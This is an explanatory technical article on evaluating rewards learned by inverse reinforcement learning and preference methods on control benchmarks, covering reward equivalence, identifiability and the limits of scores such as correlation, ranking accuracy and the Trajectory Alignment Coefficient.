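# Evaluating learned reward functions: accuracy, sample efficiency, variance and transfer on control benchmarks

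## Learning a reward from behaviour, and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and it adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function, and normally a person writes it. This is easy for chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is not clear what to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations of behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is good, and infers a reward function that would make it so. Related methods infer the reward from a person's choices between pairs of behaviours.

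The reward function an algorithm infers is hard to check on a real task, because researchers use these methods when the true one is missing. They therefore compare the algorithms on control benchmarks, which are simulated tasks, from small grids to jointed robots, with built-in reward functions. The built-in function is the true reward, and the function an algorithm infers is the learned reward.

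### A drone in a storm

In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give students a navigation problem in which a drone must cross a 20 by 20 grid to reach a goal cell during a storm. The drone's state is the cell it occupies, so there are 400 states. Its actions are up, down, left, right and land, and landing keeps it in the same cell.

The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. Here they depend on the drone's distance d from the storm's eye. The wind overrides a move with probability exp(−d²/200) and pushes the drone in a random direction; otherwise the drone goes the way it steers. The wind overrides every move at the eye and about 30% of moves in the top left corner, where the drone starts.

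The textbook charges a cost of 1 for each step that the drone spends away from the goal. A reward is a cost with its sign flipped, so the reward is −1 per step elsewhere and 0 at the goal. (The textbook also has a fuel limit and a crash penalty, which the definitions can do without.) A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

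r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and still air, a drone three moves from the goal that flies straight there has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. If a detour adds two moves, the return drops to about −4.10.

A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Continuous control tasks have the same parts, but the state is typically a list of positions, joint angles and velocities, and the action is a list of forces, so there are too many states to list in a table.

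### What the methods take in and give out

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines the IRL problem as finding a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, given an MDP without its reward and a set of expert trajectories. Too many rewards satisfy this condition. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because every policy then has a return of zero. Each family of IRL methods in effect uses a different way of choosing among the possible rewards.

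Maximum-entropy IRL, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 and 2010, usually describes the reward as a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s,a). For the drone, the features might be whether the cell is the goal and how close the storm is. Many policies collect the same expected discounted feature totals as the expert, and the method picks the one with the most entropy, which spreads its probability most evenly over actions. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes this as treating the demonstrations as optimal and staying as uncertain as possible about everything else. The algorithm repeatedly finds the policy that maximises reward plus entropy under the current weights, works out which features that policy collects, and shifts the weights towards features the expert collects more of than the policy does. The classic version needs demonstrations,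 features, a complete list of states and the dynamics, which confines it to small discrete tasks. It returns a weight vector and a policy. Later versions replace the weighted sum with a neural network and the exact calculation with samples.

Maximum-likelihood IRL gets to much the same place by another road. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, pose it as one problem inside another. The inner problem is to find, for reward parameters θ, the policy π_θ that maximises return plus an entropy bonus. The outer problem is to choose the θ that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable under π_θ. The gradient of the outer objective is

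E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ)] − E_πθ[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ)],

so each update raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the learner's own. If expert and learner behave alike, the two terms cancel and the reward stops moving. Zeng and colleagues prove that with a linear reward this problem is the mathematical dual of maximum-entropy IRL and has the same solution. To save computation they do not solve the inner problem afresh each time, but alternate one policy step with one reward step. Their method takes in demonstrations and an environment to sample from, and gives out a reward and a policy.

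Bayesian IRL, introduced by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, infers a posterior distribution over reward functions rather than a single reward. Its inputs are a prior over reward functions, the demonstrations and the dynamics. For each candidate reward, it computes Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It assumes that the expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), up to a constant that scales Q, so better actions are more likely but mistakes are possible. Rawat and Rust describe the output as a set of samples from the posterior. To score this output against a true reward, an evaluator must first choose whether to use the average reward, the most probable one, or the whole distribution.

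Adversarial IRL (AIRL) was built for large continuous tasks with unknown dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two things side by side: a discriminator, which is a classifier that separates expert data from the learner's data, and a generator policy, which learns to produce data that the discriminator takes for the expert's. The discriminator has a prescribed form,

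D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)), with f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The part to keep is g, the learned reward. The two h terms have the form of potential shaping, a change to a reward that leaves its optimal policies as they were, and they are there to absorb such changes so that g does not have to. AIRL takes in demonstrations and a simulator, and gives out g along with the generator policy.

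A reward function can be learned from comparisons, which don't require an expert. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), a person looks at two short trajectory segments and says which is better. The learner assumes that these choices reflect an underlying reward function. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the usual model, in which the probability of preferring the first segment is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the segments' summed rewards. The method fits a reward function that makes the person's choices probable, then trains a policy on it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

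Some methods that learn from demonstrations produce a policy but no reusable reward. The simplest, behavioural cloning, treats the expert's state-action pairs as labelled examples and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. It needs no simulator, but small errors carry the policy into states that the expert never visited, where it errs more. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL as a way to skip learning a reward. GAIL trains a policy against a discriminator, much as AIRL does, but puts no structure on the discriminator. The discriminator's output guides the policy during training, but it compares the expert only with the current policy. Fu and colleagues point out that at the optimum, where the policy matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so using that output as a reward would not favour any behaviour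 over another.

IQ-Learn, a later method, learns a reward only indirectly, by learning a Q-function from which a reward can be recovered. Zeng and colleagues argue that this reward is inaccurate because the estimated Q-function depends heavily on the dynamics of the training environment and does not exactly satisfy the equation that should link it to a reward.

### The test with a hidden reward

The usual benchmark procedure has five steps.

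1. Take a task that comes with a reward function.
2. Train an expert on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Run the expert and record its trajectories as demonstrations.
4. Hide the reward. Give the learner the demonstrations and, if the method needs one, the simulator without its reward signal.
5. Bring the true reward back and use it to score what the learner produced.

Ho and Ermon followed this pattern in 2016 on nine physics-based tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid walk. They trained the experts on each task's true cost function, then sampled datasets with varying numbers of trajectories, each with about 50 state-action pairs. Fu and colleagues did the same a year later for AIRL, and explained that hiding the reward imitates the situation of someone who wants a task done but would rather not write a reward by hand.

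For comparisons, the experimenter also has to simulate the judge. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) generates trajectories with an expert trained on the true reward, which takes a random action at each step with probability ε. Varying ε from 0 (pure expert) to 1 (pure noise) produces trajectories that range from good to very poor. The paper then uses the true reward to label every pair. Datasets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories yield 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, so the amount of data differs greatly depending on whether one counts trajectories or labels. The simulated judge in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also prefers the segment with more true reward, but grades the preference on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a judge who cannot tell which segment is better.

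The argument for simulating preferences is that little can be measured without a known reward. Christiano and colleagues explain that, in their set-up, they can measure how much reward the trained agent collects if a reward function generates the preferences, but can otherwise only judge by eye whether the agent does what people wanted.

Simulated teachers are easier to learn from than people. The simulated expert pursues a single reward function, and the simplest simulated judge never makes a mistake. People's demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and they reflect considerations that the chosen features leave out. A good benchmark score therefore shows that a method works when its assumptions about the teacher roughly hold, but not how well it would work with people. A method that fails even under these conditions is unlikely to do well with people.

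### Four questions, and why imitation does not answer them all

The same procedure can test four things: whether the learned reward is right, how much data the method needed, how much the results vary between runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's randomness), and whether the reward still works if the environment changes. Demonstrations and practice in the simulator count as separate kinds of data, because a method can need little of one and a lot of the other. Data use and variation can be measured for behavioural cloning and GAIL as well as for AIRL. Accuracy and transfer of the reward can be tested only if the method outputs one.

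The rollout method tests a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's true return. Ho and Ermon observed in 2016 that many IRL algorithms were judged by the actions their learned costs lead to. But a policy that does as well as the expert doesn't show that the learned reward is right, and there are two short arguments for this.

A policy that closely matches the expert's expected features performs about as well as the expert even when the recovered reward differs from the true one, as Gammelli and colleagues observe. Suppose the true reward is w*·φ(s,a), where the weight vector w* has length at most 1, and let μ(π) be the expected discounted feature totals of policy π. The expected return of π is then w*·μ(π). If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, the two true returns differ by at most ‖w*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π_expert)‖ ≤ ε, whatever weights the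 learner recovered.

The second argument gives an example of a false reward that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust consider r̂(s,a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. In maximum-entropy IRL, an agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), and the value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)). If we assume that every state has value zero under r̂, then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s). The value of each state is then log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, which is consistent with the assumption. The agent's policy is proportional to exp(log π(a|s)), which is π, so the agent matches the expert exactly even though r̂ only rewards it for copying.

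This is harmless in the environment that produced the demonstrations. If V is the expert's value function, r̂ equals the true reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state, minus the V of the current state, which is a shaped version of the true reward. But V depends on the old dynamics. If the storm moves to the other side of the grid, the true reward still favours reaching the goal quickly by whatever route is now best, while r̂ still gives the highest reward for the old turns in the old cells. Fu and colleagues found analytically that the plain form of their method, without the g and h terms, has exactly this reward as its optimum.

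Adversarial methods add a further complication because their training also produces a policy. This generator policy has learned from a succession of discriminators, so its true return can be excellent even if a new learner, trained on the final g without demonstrations, would learn very little.

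## When two reward functions count as the same

A learned reward can differ from the true reward at every step and still be just as good. Multiplying every reward in the drone's task by 3, for example, doesn't change the best route across the grid. Anyone who scores a learned reward therefore has to decide which differences to ignore. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which differences these are for tasks with finitely many states and actions. They write a reward as R(s,a,s′), with one number for each combination of state, action and next state.

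### Three harmless changes

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. This multiplies every policy's return by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. The additions cancel along a trajectory, because the first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. All trajectories from the same starting state therefore gain or lose the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. The constant has to be added everywhere, including at the goal. If the drone's reward of −1 per step is raised by 2 but the goal's reward stays at 0, the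 drone earns 1 for every step it stays away from the goal.

S′-redistribution (S′ stands for the random next state) moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose steering right takes the drone right with probability 0.8, and the wind carries it up with probability 0.2. A reward of −1 for both outcomes has an expected value of −1. A reward of 0 for going right and −5 for going up has the same expected value, so replacing one with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. The reward for a transition that never happens, such as a jump across the grid, can be any number.

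A task with two states, s0 and s1, shows how misleading a shaped reward can look. The action chooses the next state, γ is 0.9, and the original reward is 1 for moving to s1 or staying there and 0 otherwise. With Φ(s0) = 0 and Φ(s1) = −10, the shaped reward is 1 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −8 for moving from s0 to s1 and 0 + 0 − (−10) = 10 for moving back. In the table, the value of a move is the return from making it and then acting optimally.

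| Move | True reward | Value of the move | Shaped reward | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 → s0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| s0 → s1 | 1 | 10 | −8 | 10 |
| s1 → s0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| s1 → s1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

The optimal policy is still to go to s1 and stay there, even though the shaped reward gives 10 for leaving. An agent that leaves receives the 10 once and then a reward of −8 when it returns, while an agent that stays receives 2 at every step, for a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Under both rewards, choosing s1 beats choosing s0 by exactly 1 in either state.

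Shaping is harmless only if its γ is the discount that the agent uses. If an agent with a different discount γ′ trains on the shaped reward, the shaping terms don't fully cancel, and each step into or within s1 is worth 10γ′ − 8 instead of 1. This value is negative when γ′ is below 0.8, so the agent's best policy is then to leave s1 and stay away.

### Three standards of sameness

The most lenient standard requires only that two rewards have the same optimal policies in one environment. It permits scaling, shaping, S′-redistribution and many other changes. Skalse and Abate show how to construct every reward it permits. Any function ψ of the state can serve as the new optimal value function. For each action in state s, the expected reward plus γ times the expected ψ of the next state must equal ψ(s) if the action was optimal under the original reward, and must be less than ψ(s) otherwise.

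In the two-state task with ψ = 0, choosing s1 gives a reward of 0 in both states, and we can set the reward to −1 for staying in s0 and −100 for leaving s1. The optimal policy stays the same, but the ranking of the other policies changes. Starting in s0, a policy that switches state at every step has a return of about 5.3 under the true reward, against 0 for a policy that never leaves s0. Under the new reward, switching is much worse, at about −474 against −10. This matters in practice because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, and the lenient standard does not require the two rewards to agree on which of two imperfect policies is better.

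Under a stricter standard, two reward functions count as the same if they order all policies the same way in one environment. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

Under the third standard, two reward functions count as the same if they give the same optimal policies under any dynamics. Scaling and shaping still meet this standard, but S′-redistribution does not, because it keeps the expected reward the same only under the original probabilities. If the storm grows and carries the drone up half the time, the rewards of 0 and −5 average −2.5, while the reward of −1 for both outcomes still averages −1. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards differ by scaling and shaping alone exactly when they rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given start in the same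 way. This condition is somewhat stronger than the third standard and covers the ranking of every policy under every dynamics.

Some algorithms learn a reward r(s,a) that does not depend on the next state. Such a reward cannot include the shaping term γΦ(s′) itself, only its expected value under the training dynamics. In effect, the algorithm has shaped the reward and then redistributed it, and the redistribution is valid only for those dynamics.

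In the two-state task, a shaped reward can lead to the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change. Suppose the true reward depends only on the action, giving 1 for choosing s1 and 0 for choosing s0, and the learned reward has the shaped values from the table. Now suppose the exit from s1 jams, so that both actions leave the agent in s1. The best policy under the true reward is to choose s1 forever, for a return of 10. But the learned reward gives 10 per step for choosing s0 and only 2 for choosing s1, so an agent trained on it will choose s0 forever and get a true return of 0.

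### What one expert reveals

If an algorithm knows the dynamics and has unlimited demonstrations from one expert in one environment, how much it can learn about the reward depends on how the expert chooses its actions.

Take an expert that maximises its return plus α times the entropy of its action choices, as maximum-entropy IRL assumes. Its policy satisfies three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

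V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Taking the logarithm of the last equation and substituting the first gives

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

We get π from the demonstrations and the expectation from the dynamics, but V can be any function of the state. For any choice of V, we can compute r from the formula and set Q = α log π + V. Then α log Σₐ exp(Q/α) equals V + α log Σₐ π(a|s), which is V because the probabilities sum to 1. All three equations hold, so the expert's policy is optimal for this r too. The drone's task has 400 states and 5 actions, so a reward r(s,a) consists of 2,000 numbers. The policy places 1,600 independent constraints on them, which leaves 400 degrees of freedom, one for each state.

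In the two-state task with α = 1, the expert chooses s1 about 73% of the time in both states. This behaviour fits the true reward, with V about 13.1 in both states, and fits the shaped reward exactly as well, with V(s1) raised to 23.1. Doubling the true reward, however, would raise the 73% to 88%. The expert's behaviour therefore determines the scale of the reward if α is known, but only the ratio r/α otherwise.

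An expert that always takes the best action reveals much less about the reward than a noisy one. In the two-state task it chooses s1 every time, whether the advantage of doing so is 1 or one millionth. Its demonstrations therefore give only inequalities between the values of actions, while the noisy expert's give equations. If the reward depends only on the current state, these inequalities reduce to R(s1) ≥ R(s0), which even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies. If several actions are equally good and the expert shows only one of them, an observer cannot distinguish a tie from a preference, and Skalse and Abate prove that the demonstrations then fail to determine even the set of optimal policies. Demonstrations that include all the optimal actions do determine that set, but generally not the ordering of the other policies.

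Researchers established these results over two decades. Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000 and described which rewards could make an expert's behavior optimal when the reward depends only on the state. In 2002, the economists Magnac and Thesmar settled the case where the expert's choices are noisy for dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to infer people's preferences from their decisions over time. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recounts, they proved that any two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential.

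Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the corresponding result for entropy-regularised experts with rewards r(s,a). They assumed finitely many states and actions, but expected the results to carry over largely to continuous tasks, with some technical care. Skalse extended the analysis to rewards R(s,a,s′), which introduces S′-redistribution, in a 2023 paper with Farrugia-Roberts, Russell, Abate and Gleave and in the later work with Abate. The extension also covers the noisy expert that Bayesian IRL assumes. For both kinds of noisy expert, the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. With unlimited data and the right model of the expert, an algorithm can therefore recover the correct ordering of all policies in the training environment.

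The source of the expert's mistakes matters because the mistakes carry this extra information. Rawat and Rust note that an exactly optimal policy is almost always deterministic, while real behaviour looks random. Economists explain the randomness by circumstances that the decision-maker sees and the researcher doesn't. If these circumstances add independent shocks with a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail) to the value of each action, the choice probabilities take the same form as the entropy-regularised expert's. This is a reason to take the model seriously for people, but a weaker one for a simulated expert, whose randomness comes from the algorithm that trained it. Unless that algorithm also maximised an entropy bonus, how often the expert makes a mistake need not reflect how much reward the mistake loses.

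Comparisons can narrow down a reward function more than demonstrations can. In the usual model, the log-odds that a judge prefers one segment to another equal the difference between their summed rewards. If segments can be as short as one transition, the log-odds give the difference between any two rewards, which determines the reward function up to an additive constant. If the judge never makes a mistake, however, the comparisons give only the order of the segments' summed rewards.

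### Fixing one reward by assumption

An algorithm can still single out one reward if it assumes something more about the true one. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume that the average reward in each state is known for some reference policy ν:

Σₐ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

This is called a normalisation. The simplest version is to assume that one action, called the anchor, has zero reward in every state. In economics, the anchor is often the option of doing nothing. Another version is to assume that the rewards of all actions in a state sum to zero.

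The normalisation works because it adds one equation per state, matching the one unknown per state, V(s). Averaging the formula for r over ν gives these equations, which are linear and have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. In the two-state task, we can correctly assume that choosing s0 gives zero reward in both states. The equations then give V = 13.1 in both states, and the recovered reward is 0, 1, 0, 1, exactly the true one.

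Now suppose the assumption is slightly wrong. The anchor is the action of staying put, and the researcher correctly believes that its reward is 0 in s0 but believes that it is 2 in s1, when it is actually 1. The recovered reward is then 0, −8, 10, 2, the shaped reward from the table. An error of 1 in one value has produced errors of 9 and 10 in two others. In general, if g(s) is off by Δ(s), the recovered reward is off by c(s) − γE[c(s′)], where c(s) is the discounted total of Δ that the reference policy would collect starting from s. If the error persists along the reference policy's path, c can therefore be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large as the error in g. If Δ is the same in every state, the whole reward shifts by a constant, which is harmless.

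The demonstrations cannot reveal the mistake, because both rewards predict the same 73%. Both also rank all policies correctly in the training environment. The mistake shows up only if the environment changes, as it did when the exit jammed.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the same kind of normalisation in an algorithm called GenPQR. It first estimates the expert's policy by classification. It then uses repeated regression to estimate the value of following ν under the reward log π − g, and computes the normalised reward from that value. The paper tests GenPQR on a simulated task with continuous states and averages the results over 100 seeds. With 1,000 trajectories in which the anchor action is rare, the mean squared error of the recovered reward is 0.76, against 1.48 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that also uses an anchor. The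 true reward in these experiments satisfies the anchor assumption by design, so the results don't show how well GenPQR works when that assumption is false.

One experiment replaces the anchor assumption with measurements. GenPQR estimates the expert's average reward in each state from a second dataset, which records states and noisy rewards but not actions. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error is 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR relies on the anchor. However, this approach requires measurements of the reward, and people usually turn to IRL because they have none.

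Normalisation also cannot correct a wrong model of how the expert chooses actions. Any policy π that gives every action positive probability is exactly optimal for the reward log π under entropy regularisation. As the GenPQR paper acknowledges, the method will therefore return a well-defined reward even if the expert chose its actions quite differently, and that reward need not be the one the expert was pursuing.

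Some researchers choose one reward without claiming that it is the true one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks a least-squares representative from the set of compatible rewards. This gives statisticians a definite target to estimate, but there is no reason to expect the true reward to be the least-squares one.

### What accuracy can mean

Skalse and Abate reject measuring accuracy by the size of the difference between the learned reward and the true one. A reward and a large multiple of it can be far apart although they order policies identically, and a tiny reward is close to its negative although the two order policies in opposite ways. The measure also misranks rewards in the two-state task. An agent trained on the shaped reward learns exactly the right policy, but that reward is at a Euclidean distance of about 13.5 from the true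 reward. A reward of zero everywhere, from which an agent learns nothing, is at a distance of only 1.4.

A fair score has to ignore the differences that the data could never settle, and these depend on the expert. If the expert is noisy in the way the algorithm assumes, it is reasonable to demand the correct ordering of all policies in the training environment. If the expert is deterministic, an algorithm can fail that test without having made any mistake, since many different orderings are consistent with what it saw. The most one can ask of it is a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. (Some researchers make the whole set of such rewards, the feasible set, the thing to be estimated.)

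A learned reward can order policies perfectly without capturing the expert's goal. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the reward log π, which scores actions only by how likely the expert is to take them, gives exactly the right difference in return between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same. Comparing policies in the training environment therefore cannot show whether an algorithm has recovered the expert's goal or only learned to copy the expert's behaviour. Showing that requires a different environment, or further demonstrations collected in one.

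The evaluator of a benchmark can still compare reward values directly, because they know the true reward and can apply the same normalisation to both rewards before subtracting, whether or not the true reward already satisfied it. If we shift the shaped reward in the two-state task by a potential so that choosing s0 gives zero reward in both states, it becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and its distance from the true reward drops from 13.5 to 0. The normalisation here is a scoring convention and requires no assumption about what the expert wanted. When the two rewards are not equivalent, the choice of ν still affects how much each remaining error counts.

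## Simple scores: correlation, ranking accuracy and policy return

Many common scores skip the normalisation step. Some compare the raw reward values, some compare how the two rewards rank trajectories, and others measure the true return of a policy trained on the learned reward.

### Comparing reward values

The mean squared error is the average of (R̂(s,a,s′) − R(s,a,s′))² over a sample of transitions, where R is the true reward and R̂ the learned one. If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, an evaluator can compare the weights instead, using ‖ŵ − w‖². Both measures penalise harmless scaling and shaping. Comparing weights can even penalise a reward that is exactly right. If two features always have the same value, moving weight from one to the other changes ŵ but not the reward. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids direct comparison because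 different methods may learn rewards with different functional forms.

Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two rewards over the sampled transitions, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't change when either reward is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so any change that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. This invariance is too broad, because such a change can alter the best policy. For example, a path with rewards of 3 and 3 has a higher total than one with rewards of 5 and 0. Changing the 5 to 50 makes the second path better, but the Spearman correlation between the old and new rewards is still 1.

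Shaping can change both correlations. In the two-state task, the true rewards for the four moves are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the equivalent shaped rewards are 0, −8, 10, 2. If we weight the moves equally, the true rewards differ from their mean by −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and the shaped rewards differ from their mean by −1, −9, 9, 1. The products of these differences add up to −8, and their squares add up to 1 for the true rewards and 164 for the shaped rewards. The Pearson correlation is therefore −8/√(1 × 164), or about −0.62, even though the two rewards rank all policies identically.

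A harmful error can score much better. Suppose a learned reward is correct for three of the moves but gives 0.4 instead of 1 for staying in s1. An agent trained on it does best by leaving s1 and coming back, which earns 1 every second step. The table's last column shows the true return from s0 of the optimal policy under each learned reward.

| Learned reward | Mean squared error | Pearson | Spearman | True return |
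|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped: 0, −8, 10, 2 | 45.5 | −0.62 | −0.45 | 10 |
| Flawed: 0, 1, 0, 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 5.3 |

All three scores are better for the reward that halves the agent's return. One remedy is to remove the shaping from both rewards before correlating them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes EPIC, a distance based on this idea.

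Plain correlation is a fairer test of methods that learn from a noisy judge's comparisons of single transitions than of IRL methods, because IRL methods learn from demonstrations, which don't determine the reward's shaping.

The result also depends on which transitions the evaluator samples. If they all come from an expert that always chooses s1, the true reward is 1 at every step, so it has no variance and the correlation is undefined.

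### Comparing returns

An agent maximises its return, so it makes sense to compare returns instead of individual rewards. Earlier papers included scatter plots of episode returns under the learned reward against returns under the true reward. Gleave and colleagues summarised these plots with a score called episode return correlation (ERC). If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of returns, the ERC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect anticorrelation.

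This removes the effect of shaping if every episode starts in the same state and never ends, because shaping then adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every return. If episodes end after T steps, shaping also adds γᵀΦ(s_T), so they must also end in the same state.

Shaping can lower the correlation when the start state is random. Suppose episodes in the two-state task start in s0 or s1 with equal probability. From each start, we record one episode that always chooses s1 and one that always chooses s0. The true returns are 10 and 0 from either start. The shaped returns are 10 and 0 from s0 but 20 and 10 from s1, because the potential of s1 is −10. The correlation is 0.71 instead of 1. If we lower the potential of s1 to −100, the correlation drops to 0.10.

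Shaping can also make opposite rewards look alike. If the true reward and its negative are each shaped with a potential of −100 in s1, every episode that starts in s1 gains 100 under both rewards. That gain is much larger than the differences in return between good and bad behaviour, so the correlation between the two sets of returns is 0.98.

Gleave and colleagues show that shaping can push the ERC distance between any two rewards towards either extreme. In their PointMass experiment, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. ERC gave a distance of 0.56 between a reward for being at the origin and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is 0. Continuous benchmarks normally use random starts, so the problem is not rare.

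### Telling good trajectories from bad

Ranking accuracy is the share of trajectory pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order, so random guessing scores about 50%. The right order can come from the true reward, a person's judgment, or a record of which attempts succeeded.

The flawed reward in the table can have perfect ranking accuracy even though an agent trained on it will pick the wrong policy. Suppose three policies start from s0. The first always chooses s1, the second switches state at every step, and the third never chooses s1. Their true returns are 10, 5.3 and 0, but their returns under the flawed reward are 4.6, 5.3 and 0. The flawed reward ranks two of the three pairs correctly, and its accuracy is 100% if the evaluator compares only the best policy with the worst.

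Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how hard the pairs are to rank. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, measured accuracy for three models on tasks of increasing difficulty. The models ranked 72–77% of pairs correctly on picking up and placing objects. Accuracy was in the low to mid 60s on pouring and reorienting objects, and 52–62% on tool use, which is close to guessing.

High accuracy does not guarantee that an agent can learn from the reward. *Event2Reward* (2026) trained a network to compare successful and failed robot trajectories. The network picked the successful one in 92.6% of comparisons when it came first and 99.3% when it came second. But agents trained with the network's rewards had a mean area under the learning curve of 19.4% on four tasks, compared with 36.7% for agents trained with a version that learned from relations between stages of progress instead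 of preferences. The rewards came from a different output of the network, which estimates progress at each step, so this isn't a pure test of ranking accuracy. Still, a network can rank whole trajectories correctly without giving rewards at the right steps, and an agent may need well-timed rewards to learn quickly.

Accuracy and policy quality sometimes rise together. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a method that learns both the direction and the strength of each preference. The experiments covered three simulated robots and a highway-merging task, with 5,000 simulated comparisons and five runs per configuration. The method's reward models were generally more accurate than those of the usual preference model, and the policies trained on them performed better. Accuracy may therefore be useful for comparing similar methods on the same data, even though a given percentage is not very informative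 on its own.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed a ranking score for people who have to choose a reward function without knowing the true one. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and the candidate reward ranks the same set by return. The set can also include probability distributions over trajectories, which the reward ranks by expected return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is the agreement between the two rankings, measured by a statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

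TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, the score equals twice the ranking accuracy minus 1.

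The paper gives the example of a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this policy above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of options, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. TAC detects the disagreement but doesn't measure how serious it is. Under this reward, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

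Assuming that episodes never end, Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC is unchanged by positive scaling, and by shaping if the two items in each pair have the same start-state distribution. The shaping condition is easier to meet than ERC's because different pairs can have different start-state distributions, but it still excludes comparisons between single trajectories that start in different states.

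The choice of trajectories matters as much for TAC as it does for accuracy. If they all come from one region, TAC can't detect errors elsewhere. The paper suggests collecting varied behaviour from agents partially trained on different rewards. In the one small task where the researchers checked, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

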